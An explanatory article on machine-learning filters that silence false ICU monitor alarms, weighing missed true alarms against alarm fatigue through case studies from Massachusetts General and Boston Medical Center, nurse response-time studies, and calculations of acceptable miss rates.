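# Silencing clinical alarms with learned models: missed true alarms and the weighing of errors in critical care

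## How a bedside alarm works and what silencing one can cost

An intensive care unit is a hospital ward for patients whose heart, breathing or circulation may fail within minutes. A monitor beside each bed measures these functions continuously and sounds an alarm when a measurement looks dangerous. Most of the alarms are false. In *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014) checked 12,671 heart-rhythm alarms from one month at a San Francisco hospital and judged 88.8% of them false, though a single patient had set off nearly half of the 12,671. Staff who hear many alarms that need no response start to answer slowly or not at all. Clinicians call this alarm fatigue, and investigators have linked deaths to it.

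Engineers have responded with learned models, programs that learn from labelled examples to tell false alarms from real ones and silence the false ones. These models also silence some real alarms. How many of these errors a hospital should accept depends on what an alarm is, where the software runs, and what happens to a patient whose alarm nobody hears.

### From the sensor to the nurse

Sticky electrodes on the chest pick up the heart's electrical activity, which the monitor draws as an electrocardiogram (ECG). Each beat of the lower heart chambers appears as a sharp spike, the QRS complex. Different combinations of electrodes give different views of the heart, called leads. The San Francisco units used five electrodes, which gave seven leads, but the bedside screen showed only two. A finger sensor shines light through the skin to measure how much oxygen the blood carries, and some patients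 also have an arterial line, a thin tube in an artery that measures blood pressure beat by beat. Both also supply a pulse signal, which shows whether blood is moving with each heartbeat. The ECG can't show this because it records only electrical activity.

The monitor computes numbers such as heart rate and oxygen saturation from these waveforms. A threshold alarm goes off when a number stays outside its limits for a few seconds; the San Francisco defaults were 50 and 130 beats a minute for heart rate and 90% for oxygen saturation. A rhythm alarm goes off when a program detects a dangerous pattern in the ECG. Five or six seconds without a QRS complex count as asystole, or cardiac standstill. Six or more consecutive beats from the lower chambers at 100 a minute or faster count as ventricular tachycardia (VT), which is sometimes fatal. Technical alarms signal equipment problems. A detached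 ECG lead can rank as high priority because, as *Performance and safety of a novel, cable-free, patch-based, and AI-enhanced ECG monitoring* notes, the patient may then have no working monitor.

An alarm condition is the state in which the monitor has determined that a hazard to the patient may exist. The alarm signal is the sound, light or message that alerts staff to it. The international alarm standard, IEC 60601-1-8, relies on this distinction. Every form of silencing also relies on it, because the software withholds the signal while the condition remains.

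Monitors signal how urgent an alarm is. The San Francisco monitors gave repeated sets of three beeps for a crisis such as asystole, two beeps for a warning, one for an advisory and a silent line of text for everything else. Other monitors use colours. In the neonatal unit described in *Reducing Alarm Burden in a Level IV Neonatal Intensive Care Unit*, yellow means a value has crossed a limit but life is not in acute danger, and red means a possible threat to life or a critical device failure.

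The signal appears at the bedside and at a central station, where staff can watch many beds on a set of screens. Sowan, Reed and Staggers (2016), in *Role of Large Clinical Datasets From Physiologic Monitors in Improving the Safety*, describe a Texas hospital where alarms flash in both places and the central station logs them. A nurse in one private room may not hear an alarm in another, so in the Dutch unit that *The heuristics of nurse responsiveness to critical patient monitor and ventilator alarms* examines, critical alarms also go to handheld devices. Each nurse there typically looks after two patients.

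### True, false and actionable alarms

An alarm is true if the event it signals happened in the patient. For asystole, Drew and colleagues required either that the pressure in an artery fell to near zero at the same moment or that the patient's record documented a cardiac arrest. Of 792 asystole alarms, 260 were true.

A loose or moving electrode is a common source of false alarms. In one alarm from San Francisco, six of the seven leads showed rapid waves that looked just like VT. The seventh, lead III, showed ordinary heartbeats, and both the arterial and the finger waveforms kept pulsing at the normal rate. Lead III does not use the right-arm electrode, so the researchers guessed that a right-handed patient was doing something like brushing their teeth. The bedside screen displayed only two leads, and lead III was not one of them, so a nurse who relied on the ECG there would have seen what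 looked like a dangerous rhythm.

An actionable alarm is a true alarm that requires a response from staff, and many true alarms are not actionable. The Texas log contains a likely example. Just after midnight, a red alarm sounded because a patient's oxygen saturation reading had dropped to 70%, below the 78% limit. The alarm condition ended seven seconds later, and somebody pressed the silence button eight seconds after that. If the reading was right and the patient recovered without help, the alarm was true but not actionable. We can't confirm this from the log alone. The ECG leads at the same bed came off about half a minute later, so someone may have been moving the patient, and movement can also disturb a finger sensor.

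Most true VT alarms are not actionable. Drew and colleagues excluded one patient whose implanted device had ended 334 episodes, which left 168 true VT alarms. Only 12 of these lasted at least thirty seconds, and treatment guidelines advise against rhythm drugs for shorter episodes. All 12 were life-threatening, and they occurred in six patients, five of whom died. A filter that silences a true VT alarm will therefore usually hide an episode that would have stopped by itself, but if its errors fall evenly across these alarms, about one in fourteen will hide a life-threatening episode.

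### What a filter can do to sensitivity

A learned filter is applied only after the monitor has raised an alarm. Clifford, Silva and colleagues (2015) set up a public competition, described in *Reducing False Arrhythmia Alarms in the ICU*, in which each program received the waveforms leading up to an alarm and had to decide whether the alarm was real. Their simple sample program used fixed rules. If the monitor reports an extremely fast heart rate while a clean blood-pressure wave shows a normal one, the program suppresses the alarm. A flat pulse signal can mean a stopped heart or a sensor that has fallen off, so the program suppresses an asystole alarm only if it finds a pulse signal of good quality. The organisers warned that this approach was particularly unsuitable for ventricular tachycardia (VT).

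Because the filter never examines the hours in which the monitor stayed quiet, it cannot rescue an event that the monitor overlooked. Sensitivity is the share of real events that end in an alarm signal, and with two stages in a row it follows a simple product:

overall sensitivity = monitor sensitivity × (1 − missed-alarm rate)

The missed-alarm rate is the share of the monitor's true alarms that the software silenced. Sensitivity after filtering is the monitor's original sensitivity multiplied by one minus this rate. That multiplier can never exceed one, so with the monitor's settings unchanged, the best possible filter leaves sensitivity where it was.

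Real counts help here. Syed and Yasaei (2026), in *Certified AI Triage of ICU Alarms*, tested a model on 482 VT alarms. They trained it three times from different random starting points, and the run that silenced the most true alarms gave these results:

| | Silenced | Not silenced | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True alarms | 3 | 134 | 137 |
| False alarms | 256 | 89 | 345 |
| All alarms | 259 | 223 | 482 |

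The filter silenced 256 of 345 false alarms, a false-alarm reduction of 74%. It also silenced 3 of 137 true alarms, a missed-alarm rate of 2.2%. The real share of silenced alarms, meaning the share that were true, is 3 of 259, or 1.2%. These last two percentages are easy to confuse, but one can change while the other stays the same. If the monitor had produced twice as many false alarms and the filter had caught the same proportion of them, the real share would have fallen to 0.6%, even though the filter would have silenced the same three true alarms.

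A dataset of only alarms contains no events that the monitor missed, so the monitor's sensitivity has to come from other data. Suppose 144 real episodes occurred and the monitor caught 137 of them, a sensitivity of 95.1%. A filter that keeps 97.8% of those true alarms leaves 134, so the combined sensitivity is 93.1%. When a developer reports that a model "keeps 97.8% of true alarms", that figure accounts for the three episodes the filter silenced but not the seven the monitor missed.

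A hospital could get around this ceiling by setting its monitors to alarm more readily and leaving the filter to remove the extra false alarms, which raises the first factor in the product. The usual argument for silencing, though, concerns the chance that staff respond to an alarm in time, which the formula leaves out. Suppose they respond in time to 90% of true alarms without the filter. With a missed-alarm rate of 2.2%, they would have to respond in time to 92% of the remaining true alarms to catch as many as before. With a missed-alarm rate of 8%, they would have to respond to nearly 98%.

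### Gentler options than silence

A suppressed alarm never sounds, while a delayed alarm sounds only if the condition lasts for a fixed time. A ten-second delay would have removed the seven-second oxygen alarm in Texas without any judgement about whether it was true, but it would have made every real oxygen alarm ten seconds late. Waiting can also give a program more data for its decision. *Machine Learning and Decision Support in Critical Care* reports that the winning programs in the 2015 competition silenced 88% of false alarms and 8% of true ones when they had to decide at once, and 80% and 1% when they had thirty more seconds of data.

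Lowering an alarm's priority keeps the signal but makes it less insistent. The San Francisco hospital had moved runs of three to five ventricular beats from crisis to advisory, so a single beep replaced a set of three that repeated endlessly. Rerouting sends the signal to another place, such as the responsible nurse's phone. The Dutch unit used the handheld alarm in addition to the bedside one. If the handheld alarm replaces the bedside sound, the room is quieter, but a colleague standing next to the patient hears nothing.

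Besides sounding or silencing an alarm, the software can defer it, passing it to a person because the evidence is unclear. Syed and Yasaei call deferral "a need-for-review category, not an alert". For a patient in cardiac arrest, a deferred alarm that sits in a queue for twenty minutes has the same effect as a silenced one.

### Why the two errors are unequal

A false alarm sends a nurse to the bed needlessly and may disturb the patient's sleep, but silencing a true alarm can lead to the patient's death. Resuscitation experts also weigh errors unequally. The American Heart Association's *Part 7* (2025), its guideline on basic life support for adults, recommends chest compressions for anyone who is unresponsive and not breathing normally, because needless compressions carry little risk, while withholding them from someone whose heart has stopped does great harm. The comparison is limited because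 few people ever receive needless compressions, whereas the same nurses hear false alarms all day, and each one may make the next response a little slower. So a missed alarm deserves a heavy but finite weight, which the 2015 competition had to express as a number.

The harm from silencing a true alarm can grow with each minute that treatment is delayed. In ventricular fibrillation, the lower chambers of the heart quiver and pump no blood, and the treatment is an electric shock. In *Association Between Delay to First Shock and Successful First-Shock Ventricular Fibrillation Termination*, Stieglis, Verkaik and colleagues (2024) followed 3,723 Dutch patients whose fibrillation began outside hospital in front of witnesses. Each additional minute before the first shock was associated with a 6% lower probability of surviving to leave hospital, after adjustment for age, sex and circumstances. This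 reduction is relative and compounds, so a five-minute delay would remove about 27% of the patient's original chance of survival, and a ten-minute delay about 46%.

Hospitals aim to be much faster, and the recommended limit for giving a shock in a shockable arrest on a ward is two minutes, as *Epinephrine before defibrillation in patients with shockable in-hospital cardiac arrest* notes. Bircher, Chan and Xu (2019), in *Delays in Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation, Defibrillation, and Epinephrine Administration All Decrease Survival*, analysed 57,312 witnessed arrests in 538 hospitals. Survival was 18.0% when a shock or adrenaline came within two minutes of the start of resuscitation, 15.0% at three to five minutes and 12.8% at six to eight. These times exclude any delay before resuscitation began, which is when a silenced alarm would add its delay. This evidence is observational, and patients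 who get a late shock may differ in other ways. *Association Between Time to Defibrillation and Survival in Pediatric In-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* reports no link between time to the first shock and survival among 477 children with shockable arrests in hospital.

If a filter silences the first alarm for a patient in arrest, another may still alert staff. Falling blood pressure and oxygen can set off threshold alarms, and the rhythm alarm often has a chance to go off again. But a filter that silences 8% of true alarms would probably silence two in a row more often than the 0.6% expected if its errors were independent. Syed and Yasaei point out that alarms from one recording share the patient, the device and the recording conditions, so a bad electrode that caused one error may well cause another. Clifford and colleagues thought it potentially dangerous even to use earlier alarms as evidence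 about later ones, because a program's earlier mistakes would affect its later decisions.

Staff are also more likely to find out about a false alarm than about a true one that was silenced. They discover a false alarm within seconds of reaching the bed, but a silenced alarm doesn't bring anyone to the bed. If the patient collapses, someone will eventually find the patient and may trace the alarm. But most of the true VT episodes in San Francisco lasted less than thirty seconds, and an episode that short can pass without anyone knowing. If all 223 remaining alarms in the table reached staff, they would notice that 60% of alarms were now true, up from 28%, but not that three true alarms had been silenced. A log helps only if it includes the withheld alarms and somebody reads it in time. The central station in Texas, for example, began overwriting its oldest entries after 90 days.

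Learning theorists call this kind of one-sided feedback apple tasting. *Apple Tasting Revisited* (2021) traces the name to a toy problem from the 1990s about a packaging plant, in which a learner judges apples by their looks and finds out whether an apple was good only by tasting it. In the formal version used in *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (Devale, Phillips and Ramaswami, 2026), the learner receives the true label only after a positive prediction. For an alarm filter, sounding the alarm is the positive prediction. Once the software silences a pattern, it receives no further labels for that pattern and cannot correct an error about it. Retraining on staff responses does not help, because staff respond only to alarms that sounded. A missed-alarm rate computed from those responses would be zero whatever the real rate was.

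Devale and colleagues summarise an earlier result for cases that arrive in an order the learner cannot choose, as alarms do. If some rule available to the learner is always right, the worst-case number of mistakes over T cases stays constant, grows with the square root of T or grows in proportion to T, depending on how rich the set of rules is. Square-root growth would mean on the order of 100 mistakes in 10,000 cases and 1,000 in a million, so the error rate would keep falling. To keep learning about the alarms it judges false, however, the filter has to let some of them sound.

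Experts can instead label stored waveforms afterwards, as the San Francisco nurses did. This adds no noise, but the errors are rare enough that a sample can miss them. If reviewers drew 50 of the 259 silenced alarms in the table at random, they would miss all three true alarms slightly more than half the time.

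## Massachusetts General Hospital, 2010: a death after unanswered alarms

The most widely publicised death that investigators have linked to alarm fatigue happened in January 2010 at Massachusetts General Hospital in Boston. *Did you hear an alarm?* (Bryan, Hopkins and Holden, 2012) gives the hospital's own account. During abdominal surgery, an 89-year-old man developed complete heart block, in which electrical signals from the upper chambers of the heart stop reaching the lower ones. Doctors treated it with drugs and a temporary pacing wire, later removed the wire, and planned to implant a permanent pacemaker on the fifth day after surgery.

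He spent more than a day in cardiac intensive care and then moved to an ordinary surgical ward, still on a monitor. On the fourth day he walked in the hall with a nurse's help and saw his family. Less than an hour after that visit, at about 10:15 a.m., staff found him without a pulse and not breathing, and could not revive him.

### Which alarms sounded

The ward's monitors used the same pattern of beeps as those in San Francisco, with three for a crisis and two for a warning. After the death, staff checked the central station and found that the patient's crisis alarms were off. The sound on his bedside monitor was also off. The hospital never established who had changed the crisis setting or when.

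The warnings still worked at the central station. It logged one for low oxygen saturation, then a prolonged one for a slow heart rate. Both made the same two beeps, so a nurse could not have told by ear that the problem had changed. Kowalczyk (2011), a Boston Globe reporter, wrote that the man's heart rate fell over 20 minutes until his heart stopped. Ten nurses on duty could not recall hearing the beeps or seeing the messages that scrolled across three hallway signs. Nurses told state investigators that constant alarms had desensitised them. Drew and colleagues quote the federal inspectors' conclusion that alarm fatigue contributed to the death.

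Alarm fatigue plausibly explains the unanswered warnings, but it may have had nothing to do with the disabled crisis alarm. Fierce Healthcare's *'Alarm fatigue' death shines light on national safety issue* attributed both to noise. In Kowalczyk (2010), *Heart alarm was off; device issues spotlight a growing national problem*, the hospital's chief nurse suggested that someone may have switched the alarm off during an earlier crisis, thinking this would only pause it. Many other monitors allowed only a pause.

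The disabled alarm is the part of the case most like a learned filter's error, because a dangerous condition produced no crisis signal and staff did not know it was missing. According to Bryan and colleagues, staff believed the system would always sound for a lethal rhythm. The monitors displayed a message that the rhythm alarms were off, but nobody recognised what it meant. The ward had received the system only eight months earlier.

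*Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect* (2007), a paper on warning systems, distinguishes people's readiness to act when an alarm sounds from their trust that all is well when it is silent. False alarms reduce that readiness, while missed events reduce that trust. The nurses in Boston had little readiness to act on alarms and too much trust in silence. A filter that removed false warnings might have made the two beeps easier to notice, but it would also have given staff another reason to trust silence.

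### What the hospital changed

Within a day of the death, the hospital disabled the off switch on all 1,100 of its heart monitors. In February it posted a nurse at every central station to listen for alarms, because its investigators had found that staff on a busy ward could not always hear them. Engineers set a minimum volume for bedside alarms, and the hospital installed more speakers and hallway signs on some wards. The Boston Globe's *MA ’alarm fatigue’ suit settled* (2011) reported that the patient's family settled with the hospital for $850,000.

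These first measures made alarms louder and harder to turn off, which does not reduce the number of alarms. A hospital task force later tried to reduce that number by introducing a daily review of whether each patient still needed a monitor and by changing some default settings that had produced alarms of little clinical value. It also ran a staff campaign with the slogan "Every Alarm Warrants Action", which is hard to reconcile with the evidence that most alarms need no action. Bryan and colleagues give no alarm counts or response times before or after the changes, so their account can't show which of them helped.

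Many safety experts wanted manufacturers to go further and make critical alarms impossible to turn off. Kowalczyk reported that an industry working group led by Philips, a monitor maker, rejected the idea after caregivers objected. Staff need to be able to quiet the alarm while they treat the patient.

### Counting the deaths

Nobody knows how many patients have died after missed alarms. Counts usually come from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which collects reports of deaths and injuries involving medical devices. ECRI Institute, a nonprofit organisation that studies device safety, found 237 reports of alarm-related deaths from 2002 to 2004 in the FDA's database. In a later search for the Globe, it found 216 deaths involving alarms on patient monitors between January 2005 and June 2010. Becker's ASC Review's *Patient Deaths From ‘Alarm Fatigue’ a Nationwide Challenge* repeats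 a figure of 566 alarm-related deaths, which ABC News took from FDA data. These totals depend heavily on which devices and years a search covers.

ECRI believes that hospitals report too few of these cases, and it found 13 more in its own files. In nearly 100 of the 216 reported deaths, the manufacturer could not determine what had gone wrong or was still reviewing the case. In 49, the hospital said there had been no warning, but the monitor's internal record showed that the monitor had worked, often with the volume too low to hear. In 25, staff had silenced the alarm, by accident or on purpose. In another 40, no alarm sounded, usually because staff had not set up the monitor properly or turned it on. Manufacturers wrote these reports and had an interest in blaming the user, although the internal records are stronger evidence than opinions.

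Some cases are worse than the one in Boston. At one hospital, Philips found that a monitor had sounded at least 19 alarms for dangerous heart rhythms over nearly two hours. Staff silenced them at the central station without treating the patient, who died. So even when a crisis alarm works and somebody hears it, the patient may not be treated.

The tallies also include deaths that a faster response might not have prevented. Pennsylvania, which had the most robust state system for reporting medical errors, recorded 35 deaths related to monitor alarms between June 2004 and the Globe's 2011 report. ECRI attributed 28 of them to staff failures, including nine to alarm fatigue. The analyst who oversaw the data said many of the patients were elderly and extremely ill, and that it was unclear whether prompt care would have saved them.

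In 2013 the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, issued an alert about clinical alarms, and it has since made alarm management a binding goal. *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time* (Bonafide et al., 2015) notes that the alert named alarm fatigue as the most common contributing factor in alarm-related sentinel events, the Commission's term for unexpected events that kill or seriously harm a patient. But investigators who already know that a patient died and that the ward was noisy will easily connect the two. To show that noise causes missed alarms, they would also need to compare how often staff respond in time on noisy and quiet wards.

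### The alarm load in San Francisco

Bryan and colleagues do not say how many alarms the Boston nurses heard that morning. The San Francisco researchers, who found 88.8% of their annotated rhythm alarms to be false, counted every alarm in 77 intensive care beds during March 2013. The monitors produced 2,558,760 alarms for 461 patients. Most appeared only as text, but 381,560 made a sound. That comes to 187 audible alarms per occupied bed per day, or about one every eight minutes. A nurse with two patients would hear one about every four minutes from those beds alone. Seventeen of the patients had a cardiac or respiratory arrest that month, so there were more than 22,000 audible alarms for each patient who arrested. Many of the other alarms signalled less serious problems that staff would still want to know about.

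Poor settings caused much of the alarm load. One patient had a persistently irregular rhythm and a heart rate that averaged 130 to 135, just above the hospital's default limit of 130. Nobody adjusted the settings, and the monitor averaged 211 alarms an hour for six days. Drew and colleagues point out that raising the limit to 150 and turning the rhythm alarm into a silent message would have removed most of these alarms without any learned model.

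The share of false alarms also varied a lot by type. It was 32% for ventricular fibrillation and 97% for ventricular bradycardia, a slow rhythm from the lower chambers, where only 40 of 1,260 alarms were true. The Boston warning was for a slow heart rate in general, so this figure doesn't transfer directly, but it shows how a nurse could learn from experience that a slow-heart alarm is usually false. The researchers counted the alarms but did not measure how staff responded, so their data can't show how the alarms affected nurses.

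### Do more alarms slow the response?

Christopher Bonafide, a paediatrician at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, led two studies that used video to measure how quickly nurses responded to alarms. For the 2015 study, his team mounted up to six cameras in each of 40 patients' rooms and filmed 36 nurses over 210 hours, with half of the sessions in intensive care and half on a general ward. When a potentially critical alarm went off with no clinician in the room, they timed how long the nurse took to enter or look in through a window or door. They compared that time with how many of the same patient's alarms in the previous two hours had needed no action.

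| Alarms needing no action, previous two hours | Intensive care, median (minutes) | Intensive care, modelled (minutes) | Ward, median (minutes) | Ward, modelled (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 1.6 | 2.8 | 9.8 | 7.7 |
| 30–79 | 6.3 | 5.3 | 11.6 | 11.5 |
| 80 or more | 16.0 | 8.5 | 8.3 | 15.6 |

The team fitted a statistical curve to all the responses, and the modelled times rise steadily in both intensive care and the ward. In the raw ward figures, however, the median response time was lowest in the noisiest group, although a quarter of the alarms in that group went unanswered for more than 57 minutes, compared with about 18 minutes in the quietest group. If noise was the cause, it made the slowest ward responses much slower but left typical ones about as fast as before. The noisiest groups were also small, with 27 alarms in intensive care and 58 on the ward.

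A patient who sets off 80 alarms in two hours may be sicker than other patients, and the nurse may be busier for reasons unrelated to the alarms. Bonafide and colleagues acknowledged that they had too few nurses and patients to adjust for these differences.

The second study was larger and did adjust for such factors. It covered 100 patients and 38 nurses on one unit over 551 hours, and Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017) summarises the results. Of 11,745 alarms, 50 were actionable. The adjusted median response time was 10.4 minutes, and this time it did not vary with the number of recent alarms that needed no action. Nurses responded in 3.5 minutes when they had a single patient and in 10.6 minutes when they had more than two. They responded to lethal rhythm alarms in 1.2 minutes. Livernois, in *Nurse response times vary with pediatric monitor alarms*,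 adds that responses slowed by 15% with each hour of the shift, which would double the response time in about five hours.

The better study did not reproduce the earlier one's effect, which is a serious problem for the simple version of the claim. Bonafide's team suggested that years of exposure might matter more than the last two hours. Nurses with less than a year of experience responded in 4.4 minutes, against 8.8 for the others, which fits that idea but also fits the idea that experienced nurses have learned which alarms can wait. Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?* reports that the average response to the actionable alarms took less than a minute, so the nurses were apparently good at picking them out. If long exposure matters more, a filter's benefit might take months to appear, and a short trial would miss it.

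### Experiments and newer studies

Nearly all the hospital evidence is observational, so workload, illness or staffing could explain the slow responses. Defenders of the claim can point to laboratory experiments that controlled alarm reliability directly. In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave 138 students a demanding task and interrupted them with alarms of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students matched their response rate to the alarms' reliability, answering roughly a quarter of the alarms when a quarter were true. The other 10% tended to answer all or none.

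If nurses did the same with the San Francisco rhythm alarms, they would answer about one in nine. The Philadelphia nurses clearly did something else, since fewer than 1% of their alarms were actionable and they reached those quickly. These nurses knew their patients, could tell a lethal rhythm alarm from a routine one, and had much more at stake than the students.

Laboratory results are also mixed. In the driving experiments of *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* (2026), participants ignored both high-reliability and low-reliability warnings. The paper cites other simulator studies in which drivers followed warnings at similar rates despite different numbers of false alarms.

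Hospital research from 2025 and 2026 has added more reports of unanswered alarms. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* (2026) reviewed 48 studies of alerts and classed the effects as mainly negative in 30 of them, with staff ignoring alarms among the consequences. *Implementing the IMPALA continuous monitoring system for paediatric critical care in Malawi* (2025) found that nurses in a children's unit ignored monitors after false alarms, moved the limits to extreme values or turned the alarms off. Zhu et al. (2025) cite several studies in which more than 60% of alarms received no timely response. That figure is little help in judging the danger unless we know how many of those alarms needed a response. *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* (2023) notes that most people accept that a higher alarm load increases fatigue, but that evidence for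 the size of the effect is lacking.

The experiments make it reasonable to believe that frequent false alarms can reduce responses to alarms. That is enough to justify correcting a badly chosen heart-rate limit, which has little downside. Justifying a filter that will silence some true alarms takes stronger evidence, because the filter's benefit must outweigh the known loss of those alarms.

### How much silencing could pay for itself

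A short calculation shows how large the benefit must be. Suppose a monitor raises N true alarms. Staff now miss a share h0 of them, so they catch N(1 − h0). A filter then silences a share s of the true alarms, which is its missed-alarm rate. With fewer false alarms around them, staff miss a smaller share, h1, of the true alarms that still sound, so they catch N(1 − s)(1 − h1). The filter increases the number they catch only if

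(1 − s)(1 − h1) > 1 − h0

which rearranges to

s < (h0 − h1) / (1 − h1)

If h0 is 5% and h1 is 3%, figures chosen only for illustration, the limit on s is 0.02 / 0.97, or about 2.1%. Out of 1,000 true alarms, staff used to miss 50. At the limit, the filter silences 21 and staff miss 29 of the remaining 979, for the same total of 50. The worst run of Syed and Yasaei's model, with a missed-alarm rate of 2.2%, would slightly exceed the limit. A filter that silenced 8% of true alarms, as the winning programs of the 2015 competition did when they had to decide at once, would leave the total unchanged only if staff had previously missed almost 11%.

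Even if the filter made the ward so quiet that staff missed none of the remaining true alarms (h1 = 0), s would still have to be below h0. A ward where nurses already catch 99% of true alarms therefore can't gain from a filter that silences 2% of them.

The answer depends heavily on h0 and h1. In Syed and Yasaei's data, filtering raised the share of true alarms from 28% to 60%. If staff behaved like the students who matched their responses to reliability, and had no other way to tell true alarms from false, they would miss 72% of true alarms before filtering and 40% of those that still sounded after it. The filter could then silence up to 53% of true alarms without causing more to be missed overall. If staff behaved like the Philadelphia nurses, who reached actionable alarms in less than a minute on average, the acceptable share might be close to zero.

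All three shares have to refer to the same kind of alarm. Counting only actionable alarms is safest, because treating every unanswered true alarm as a miss would inflate h0 and make a poor filter look acceptable. An alarm has to count as missed if it is not answered soon enough to help, and that deadline is much shorter for a cardiac arrest than for a slow fall in oxygen. The formula also assumes that the filter's errors are unrelated to the staff's. If the filter tends to silence alarms that nurses would have ignored anyway, it does less damage than the formula implies.

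Developers have measured only one of the three quantities, s, and only on stored alarms. The Philadelphia studies come closest to measuring h0, but they report response times instead of the share of actionable alarms that staff answered too late. Fifty actionable alarms are also too few, because even if nurses had answered every one in time, the true miss rate could still have been as high as about 6%. *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management* reports that intensive care nurses responded ineffectively to 61.1% of alarms before they received a manual on alarm management and to 53.1% afterwards. Putting those numbers into the formula gives a limit on s of 17%, but they cover false alarms as well as true ones, and they show the effect of a manual rather than a filter.

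None of these studies measured h1 after a learned filter had reduced the alarm load. A hospital would need about 1,500 actionable alarms before introducing the filter and as many afterward to distinguish a 5% miss rate from a 3% miss rate with conventional statistical confidence. The 20 intensive care sessions in Bonafide's first study yielded about 130 actionable alarms, so each period would require around 230 sessions, and more if alarms from the same patient tend to have the same outcome.

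## Boston Medical Center: fewer alarms through new settings and delays

Boston Medical Center removed most of the alarms on one ward without using software to identify the true ones. According to 24x7 Magazine (2015), the hospital set up a task force of nurses, doctors and engineers in 2008, while adding monitored beds. The group made small changes for two years and moved faster after a 2010 news report about alarm problems at a local hospital, probably Massachusetts General.

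Boston Medical Center's results matter to anyone considering a learned filter, because missing some true alarms is justified only if the filter removes nuisance alarms that better settings would leave in place.

### Louder alarms, and fewer of them

The task force concentrated on telemetry, the remote heart monitoring of patients on ordinary wards. Whalen and colleagues (2014), who described the project in *Novel Approach to Cardiac Alarm Management on Telemetry Units*, traced most of the audible alarms to warnings about slow or fast heart rates. These warnings stopped by themselves when the heart rate came back within its limits, whether or not anyone had looked, and sounded again the next time it crossed one. A patient whose heart rate hovered near a limit could set off the same warning all day.

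Linson (2014), in *How to Combat Alarm Fatigue*, reports that only warning alarms had preceded some life-threatening rhythm events on the unit. The hospital therefore raised the heart-rate warnings to crisis level, so that a nurse had to view each one and act on it, and set the default limits at 45 and 130 beats a minute. Nurses also tailored the settings to individual patients. More insistent alarms can make a ward quieter because a nurse who has to keep walking to the monitor has a good reason to fix the limit.

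Medical Xpress' *Boston Medical Center alleviates alarm fatigue by decreasing noise* (2014) describes a six-week pilot. Fox News (2015) reports that alarms on a 24-bed cardiac unit fell from an average of 88,000 a week to 10,000, or from about 524 per bed per day to about 60 if every bed was full. When the hospital extended the changes to all its medical and surgical units, the total fell from 1 million a week to 400,000, a smaller reduction of 60%.

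The pilot ward started with 524 alarms per bed, nearly three times the 187 audible alarms in San Francisco's intensive care units, so a hospital with better settings should expect a smaller reduction. The pilot also had no comparison ward, and it changed the limits and the priority levels together, so their effects cannot be separated.

PatientCareLink's *Boston Medical Center Tackles Alarm Fatigue and Noise* quotes James Piepenbrink, the hospital's director of clinical engineering, as saying that staff responded more because the remaining alarms "were all actionable". That is hard to take literally, because sixty alarms per bed per day would mean an intervention for every patient every 24 minutes, unless adjusting a limit counts as an intervention.

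Good settings can add useful alarms as well as remove unnecessary ones. *Understanding heart rate alarm adjustment in the intensive care units* gives the example of a patient admitted with atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm from the upper chambers, and a resting heart rate of 130 to 140, much like the San Francisco patient whose limits nobody adjusted. Raising the upper limit to 150 would stop most of the alarms. Also raising the lower limit from 50 to 100 would make the monitor sound when the rate fell below 100, so staff would know that treatment had worked.

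Similar changes had disappointing results in a transplant and cardiac intensive care unit elsewhere, which switched off nine kinds of alarm and a measurement tone, lowered the alarm volume and delayed oxygen alarms by ten seconds. Surveys of the nurses before and after the changes led to the conclusion in the paper's title: *Changes in Default Alarm Settings and Standard In-Service are Insufficient* to improve alarm fatigue. One ordinary training session may not have been enough to get nurses to adjust limits for each patient, which was central to the Boston programme.

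### How many patients it takes to find rare harm

Whalen and colleagues reported no adverse events from missed monitoring events during the pilot and half as many emergency calls for cardiac arrest. Neither result is strong evidence about safety. Cardiac arrests are so rare on a 24-bed ward that a fall from four to two could easily be chance.

The absence of adverse events is also weak evidence, for the same reason. When investigators see no events in n observations, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. Six weeks on 24 beds gives at most 1,008 patient-days, so the ward could have had a true rate of about three serious misses in that period, or one every two weeks, and still recorded none.

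Settling the question would require a very large study. *Indication‐specific event rates among hospitalized patients undergoing continuous cardiac monitoring* cites an earlier finding that telemetry changed the treatment of only 0.2% of low-risk patients admitted with chest pain. Suppose new settings hid one in ten of those useful findings, or one for every 5,000 patients. A hospital would have to follow about 15,000 patients to have a 95% chance of including even one such case, and someone would still have to notice it. The hospital would need about 740,000 patients before the change and as many after to show that useful findings had fallen from 0.20% to 0.18%, with the usual 80% power and 5% significance level. Among sicker patients, with useful findings in 2% of cases, it would still need about 73,000 in each period to detect a one-in-ten drop.

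Hospitals usually watch broader outcomes instead. *Time series evaluation of improvement interventions to reduce alarm notifications* (2026), from Philips, which sells monitors, summarises a 2020 study in which a children's hospital cut initial alarm notifications from 71 to 22 per monitored bed per day. Emergency team calls and transfers to intensive care did not change. Both are sensible to count, because a child whose early alarm was missed might well need one or the other. But most such calls and transfers have nothing to do with alarm settings, so a few extra would be hard to detect.

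Checking the removed alarms directly would take far less data. On the Boston ward, the old settings would have produced roughly 78,000 more alarms each week than the new ones. If experts reviewed a random 3,000 of these removed alarms and found none that had needed a response, the true share needing one would probably be below one in 1,000. That could still mean dozens of important alarms removed each week, so the review might have to be larger. Even then, a hospital could finish it in weeks.

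Few projects report anything of the kind. *Discrepancies between Promised and Actual AI Capabilities*, a review of continuous monitoring in hospital, describes two studies that cut alarms through filtering or staff feedback, but neither reported the effect on sensitivity.

### Waiting before sounding

The hospital could also have used delays, which prevent short alarms like the seven-second one in Texas. When a measurement crosses its limit, the monitor starts a timer and sounds the alarm only if the measurement stays outside the permitted range until the time is up.

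A study first published in 2009 and reported in *Signal processing, human factors, and modelling to support bedside care* (Görges, 2011) estimated what this would do in practice. An observer spent 200 hours in the rooms of 22 ventilated patients in a Utah intensive care unit and logged 1,214 alarms, including ventilator and pump alarms. The investigators called an alarm effective if qualified staff acted on it within five minutes of its end, ignored if qualified staff were present but did nothing, or silenced it from the nursing station without acting, and ineffective if nobody qualified came.

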